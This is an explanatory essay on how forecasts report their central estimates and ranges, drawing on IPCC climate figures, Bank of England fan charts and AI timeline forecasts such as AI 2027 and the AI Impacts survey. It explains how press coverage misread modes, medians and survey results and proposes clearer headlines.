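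By the Sixth Assessment, the evidence had converged enough for the IPCC to give a best estimate of climate sensitivity, 3°C. This estimate is a judgment about where several lines of evidence centre, and the IPCC doesn't define it as a mean, median or mode. A reader therefore can't tell whether the chance of a sensitivity above 3°C is 50% or somewhat more.

Suppose climate sensitivity is lognormal, with 5% of the probability below 2°C and 5% above 5°C. The mode is then 2.9°C, the median 3.2°C and the mean 3.3°C. All three round to 3°C, so the choice of statistic makes little difference to the warming estimate. It matters more for damage, which probably rises faster than the temperature. If damage were proportional to the square of the sensitivity, its expected value would be 30% higher than the damage at 3°C.

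### Sea-level rise beyond the likely range

For sea level, the IPCC does specify that its central estimate is the median. In a scenario with very high emissions, the Sixth Assessment's median for 2100 is 0.77 metres above the average for 1995 to 2014, and the likely range is 0.63 to 1.01 metres. That range covers only the processes that scientists can project with at least medium confidence.

Parts of the Antarctic ice sheet might collapse through processes that scientists understand much less well. The IPCC covered these in a separate statement instead of widening the likely range to include them. It said that, with very high emissions, a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 can't be ruled out, and it gave those figures low confidence.

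The objection to leading with likely ranges is that they can hide the part of the forecast that matters most for safety. A town would misunderstand the word "likely" if it took 1.01 metres, the top of the range, as the worst case and built its sea wall to match. If the probability outside the range is one third and splits evenly, the chance of a higher sea is about one in six, a risk few engineers would accept for a power station. Weitzman had a similar concern about climate sensitivity, because the outcomes that dominated his calculation were far above any likely range.

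The separate statement partly addresses this objection, because a planner can at least test a design against 2 metres. She can't use it to calculate an expected loss or a 99th percentile, though, because it comes without a probability. Inventing a precise probability would have been worse, but if experts can agree on even a rough range, such as 1% to 5%, publishing it would let her see whether the decision changes within that range.

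### Borrowing these practices for other forecasts

Forecasters of AI could copy several of these practices with little effort, such as naming the statistic they report. Because the Bank called its central projection a mode, Wallis could work out what loss function that implied and object to it. When a forecast is labelled only a "best estimate" or a "baseline", a critic first has to guess which statistic it is.

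Another option is to publish the parameters. The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* says the assumptions behind every chart are on its website. Readers can use the mode, the uncertainty and the skew to calculate the median, redraw the bands or find the chance of passing any threshold. For the fraud loss, the median of $10 million and the log-scale standard deviation of 1.5 are enough. If no standard curve fits the simulation, the forecaster can publish the draws or a table of quantiles.

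The IPCC's treatment of ice sheets would suit AI damage models that omit a known danger. The firm could report its fraud forecast unchanged and add that the model excludes losses from a flaw in a widely used AI system that hits many firms at once. It would also give a rough size for the loss and a statement of confidence. Readers would then know that the 95th percentile doesn't cover that case.

AI forecasters can't easily build a record like the Bank's. Since 2004 it has made about 90 quarterly forecasts that can be compared with outcomes, although the errors overlap and are far from independent. The record also has limits. In February 2026 the Bank forecast inflation of 2.0% for April, but the conflict in the Middle East pushed it to 2.8%. Leaving out the pandemic makes the fan narrower, which is reasonable only for readers who don't need to prepare for another shock of that size. Still,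 the record allows a fair test of the Bank's forecasts. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found them accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors.

The Bank can also separate errors in its assumptions from errors in its model. According to Taylor, the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributed much of the largest recent error, in late 2022, to energy prices and other global factors the Bank had not foreseen. AI forecasts that assume nobody deliberately slows development need the same separation. If governments impose a pause and a milestone arrives late, the delay alone won't show that the model of AI progress was wrong.

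A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone has only one outcome to test it against, and the forecast is no longer useful once that outcome is known. Testing shorter-term forecasts of benchmark scores is only a partial substitute.

The IPCC has faced a similar lack of evidence. For sea level, the Fifth Assessment took the range that covered the middle 90% of model results and called it only "likely" (a probability of at least 66%), because the models might share errors. On a bell curve, treating a 90% range as a 66% range multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.7. The IPCC chose the size of the adjustment by judgment, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

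A forecaster who makes this adjustment should check how it changes the headline figure. If the firm widened its fraud forecast in the same way on the log scale, the median loss would stay at $10 million, but the mean would rise from $30.8 million to about $280 million.

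## Comparing published AI forecasts that use different summaries

People compare headline figures to see whether a forecaster has changed his mind or whether two forecasters disagree. But the figures can also differ because they use different statistics, describe different events or come from different people. Press coverage of *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published in April 2025, included confusion over all three.

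### A scenario set in the most likely year

When work on the first draft of *AI 2027* began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. He moved it to 2028 shortly before publication, but the scenario still had AI overtaking humans in 2027. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode and that changing the year would have been annoying.

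Other members of the team had later medians, so Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which is the 20th percentile for arrival dates. The same post therefore described 2027 both as one team member's mode and as roughly the team's 20th percentile. A discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes the scenario's first footnote, in which 2027 is "something like our mode" and the authors' median is somewhat later. The title doesn't specify which summary 2027 is, but a careful reader could find out.

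The AI Futures Project later published a history of both men's medians for AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about 2.5 years between publication and January 2026, and Lifland's by 3.5 years. Their modes moved less. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview recorded before the next update, Lifland said the most likely year for both was still around 2028 or 2029.

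Even this history sometimes mixes forecasts of different events. Kokotajlo's November 2020 entry gives a date for the "point of no return", and his November 2023 entry gives a date by which AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

### How newspapers measured the change

The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. TechCentral.ie wrote that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", which moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2034.

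That is a delay of seven years, but only about 2.5 of them came from Kokotajlo changing his mind about AGI.

| Part of the reported delay | Length | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2028 | 1 year | Switching from his mode to his median, both from April 2025 |
| 2028 to December 2030 | 2.5 years | Kokotajlo's change of mind |
| December 2030 to 2034 | 3.5 years | Switching to another person's parameters, a later milestone and a single model run |

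The 2034 figure apparently came from the project's website. In its correction, the AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all treated the website's default display as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's median parameters. The four newspapers also compared the old mode with this display, which came from one run at central inputs and so wasn't necessarily anyone's median. The project also says that the Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc. implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.

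The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opens by saying that he expected autonomous coding to take longer than he first predicted. The Independent also quoted him as saying that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", which gave its readers a reason to doubt the 2027 baseline.

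The AI Futures Project contacted every publication named in its correction. Only one replied, and it denied any error. The project accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode prominently.

A label next to the graphs showed whose parameters the website was using. Lifland thinks journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo because he is better known. The site now shows Kokotajlo's parameters by default, which is probably a more reliable fix than a clearer label.

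### Complaints about the title

Some readers thought 2027 was a misleading year to put in the title, because the lead author's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They also worried that if 2027 passed without superintelligence, the public would dismiss the whole argument. One critic said the title would attract attention in the short term but reduce credibility later.

One co-author replied that a mode is an acceptable choice if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about using it. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and moving a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. Another defence was that people should hear about a serious danger that could arrive very soon, even if the chance of it arriving that soon is below 50%.

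Kokotajlo said he would probably have changed the title if the critic had objected before publication, and that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. Lifland told AXRP that the name had made people focus on dates more than the team expected. But he thought many readers had rightly moved towards believing that AGI could come quickly.

These replies are a better justification for the scenario's year than for its title. A story has to be set at some time, and its text has room to explain the choice. The title is too short to include that explanation, and far more people repeat the title than read the first footnote.

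A scenario built from the most likely outcome at each step can also be unusual as a whole. Lifland gave the example of a very strange event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who chose the most likely outcome for every month would leave it out, even though it has a 77% chance of happening at least once in four years. He thought the team should perhaps have included more such events, although critics would then have pointed out how unlikely each one was.

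### The medians move earlier again

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians about 1.5 years earlier. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was November 2028, close to what it had been when *AI 2027* appeared. Voss's article about a delay to 2034 came out two months later.

The August figures are not fully comparable with the earlier ones, because the AI Futures Project had only just made explicit that its forecasts assume no deliberate slowdowns. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for them, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. Part of the move back to 2028 could therefore come from the new condition, and the published medians don't show how much.

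By November, headlines were suggesting earlier dates instead. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Someone who gives that a 10% chance and someone who gives it a 60% chance could both agree with that statement.

A week later, Patel (2026) introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year" and that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These dates are 13 years apart, but they are for different events, and "expects" could mean a mode, a median or something less exact.

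Patel also gives their probabilities for the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo's is above 50% and Erdil's is about 20%. According to Patel, both agree that the difference is not huge and that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

### A median is not a share of people

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar outcome was 5% for two of the three question wordings. This does not mean that 5% of AI researchers expect extinction, though the result is easily misreported that way.

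The share of people who expect an event can differ from the group's median probability for it. If all 100 people in a survey give the event a 5% chance, the median is 5% but nobody expects it to happen. If five are certain it will happen and the other 95 give it no chance, 5% expect it but the median is zero. In the real survey, at least half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more.

"AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5%" is closer to correct, but it presents the median of widely varying answers as if the researchers had agreed on it.

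AI Impacts' *FAQ* states more carefully that "the median view puts at least a 5% chance" on extinction or similar. It includes "at least" partly because one version of the question covered only the next 100 years, and the risk over all time can't be lower than the risk over those 100 years.

The FAQ also answers critics who thought few people had answered the extinction questions. Only about a quarter of respondents saw the 100-year version, but AI Impacts assigned the three versions at random, and nearly everyone answered one of them. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. 15% of the people invited took part, so a headline should still use the phrase "researchers surveyed".

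### The dispute over "most bullish"

A summary can use the right statistic and still mislead readers about the event being forecast. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts of when AI would beat ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasting accuracy with that of superforecasters in 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

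Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the blog post left out why many superforecasters expected an early AI win, though it did not dispute the medians. It said their reasons, which the full report discussed, had little to do with forecasting skill. Many of the questions are about weather, sports and financial data, where AI has better access to information. The human baseline also comes from a single exercise with different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

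Another reason is that the institute tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually win by luck. Suppose only one system competes each time and has a 2% chance of a lucky win. Over a year of independent tests, the chance of at least one such win is 41%. A forecast of the first win will therefore be earlier than a forecast of when AI becomes reliably better.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, and the blog post said that the significance of the milestone "is debated". But the company is right that the 2028 forecast is for a benchmark result. A fair summary would have been that superforecasters expect AI to beat this benchmark sooner than the other groups do, but that many superforecasters doubt that beating it would show better judgment.

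### Five checks before comparing two figures

1. Check that both figures are about the same event, and when each forecast was made. If the events differ, one may still limit the other. For example, superintelligence can't arrive before AGI, so a forecaster's median for superintelligence can't be earlier than her median for AGI.
2. Check that both figures are the same statistic. If one is a mode and the other a median, look for a probability by a fixed date, which avoids the problem.
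3. Check the conditions. One forecast may assume that the event happens eventually, or that no government slows AI down.
4. Check whether each figure comes from one person or a group, and how the publisher combined the group's answers.
5. Check whether each figure is a model's output or a person's overall judgment.

Forecasters often adjust their models' results, so it matters whether a published median is the model's or the forecaster's own. In April 2025, two versions of the AI Futures Project's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be wrong. The AI Futures Project later said improvements to the model had moved its median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years. Lifland's own coding median moved only about two years, to 2032, and the new milestone was slightly easier. He had already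 allowed for some of the model's errors.

These adjustments go in both directions. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, while his median for AGI was about 1.5 years earlier. He thought the model underestimated the speed of progress after coding automation because it left out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy.

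Subtracting one median from another is also risky. Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. The wait for the Automated Coder and the wait from then until AGI both have long tails, so the median of the total wait is longer than the sum of the two medians.

The checks can also widen the gap between two forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 for AGI, about 21 years later than Kokotajlo's August median, but the panel's unconditional median is around 2057, which makes the gap about 29 years. The effects of Kokotajlo's no-slowdown condition and the different definitions of AGI seem too small to explain most of that gap, so the panel and Kokotajlo probably do disagree about when AGI will arrive.

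### Converting one summary into another

Sometimes a reader has one forecaster's mean and another's median and can't get the full distributions. If a forecast also gives the 90th percentile and is roughly lognormal, she can estimate the mean herself:

s = ln(90th percentile/median)/1.2816

mean = median × exp(s²/2)

For the fraud loss, the 90th percentile is 6.84 times the median. The natural logarithm of 6.84 is 1.923, so s is 1.5 and the mean is $30.8 million.

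Fitting a lognormal distribution to a median and a 90th percentile is risky because other distributions can match the same two figures. These include the Weibull, which engineers use for the lifetimes of components, and the log-logistic, which resembles the lognormal but has heavier tails.

| Curve with median 10 and 90th percentile 68.4 | 10th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
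| Weibull | 0.5 | 208 | 25.7 |
| Lognormal | 1.5 | 328 | 30.8 |
| Log-logistic | 1.5 | 558 | 71.9 |

If the forecaster also published a 10th percentile, the reader could rule out the Weibull curve, but that percentile wouldn't help her choose between the other two, whose means differ by a factor of more than two. Converting the forecast to a mode or an ordinary percentile is therefore much safer than converting it to a mean.

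A reader comparing dates should first convert each one into a wait from the day of the forecast. Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder put the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles about 5, 15 and 44 months away. The lower half of the distribution gives a log-scale standard deviation of 0.86 and the upper half gives 0.84, so a lognormal fits well. It puts the mode around March 2027 and, if the milestone is certain to arrive, the mean around the middle of 2028. The published median was November 2027, so the same forecast could be reported as three quite different dates.

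The method fails for Lifland's forecast, whose 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were about 10, 41 and 530 months away. The lower half gives s = 1.1 and a mean date in 2032, while the upper half gives s = 2.0 and a mean date in 2051. A reader who used only the median and the 90th percentile would put Lifland's 10th percentile in November 2026, but he gave June 2027. When the two halves differ this much, readers should compare the published percentiles directly instead of converting them.

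### Headlines that name their statistic

Most of these misreadings would be harder to make if the headline said what the number was.

| Unclear headline | Clearer headline |
|---|---|
| AI expert expects AGI in 2028 | Kokotajlo gives AGI a 50% chance by November 2028 if nobody slows AI down |
| Expert delays AGI to 2034 | Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moves from 2028 to late 2030 |
| Researchers see a 5% risk of extinction from AI | At least half of AI researchers surveyed put the risk of extinction or similar at 5% or more |
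| Firm expects to lose $31 million to AI fraud | Firm's AI fraud losses would average $31 million, with a 50% chance of less than $10 million |

"Expected" is a particularly unhelpful word in a headline because statisticians use it for the mean, while most people use it for what will probably happen. The firm's loss has a 77% chance of being below its expected value, so "average" is safer.

A median date is also better reported with "by" than "in", as in "a 50% chance of AGI by 2028". "AGI in 2028" sounds like a prediction for that year, even though the forecast allows for earlier and later dates.

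A range should be reported with its probability, or readers may take the ends as limits. One of Ord's readers answered the objection that three numbers would confuse most people by pointing out that US universities report the 25th and 75th percentiles of their students' admission test scores, which school pupils and their parents seem to understand.

Forecasters could test a draft headline by showing it to a few people outside the field and asking how likely they think the event is to happen after the date given. If the date is a median and most of them don't say about 50%, the headline needs rewriting. AI Impacts similarly tested its survey questions by asking people to explain aloud what they thought each one meant.
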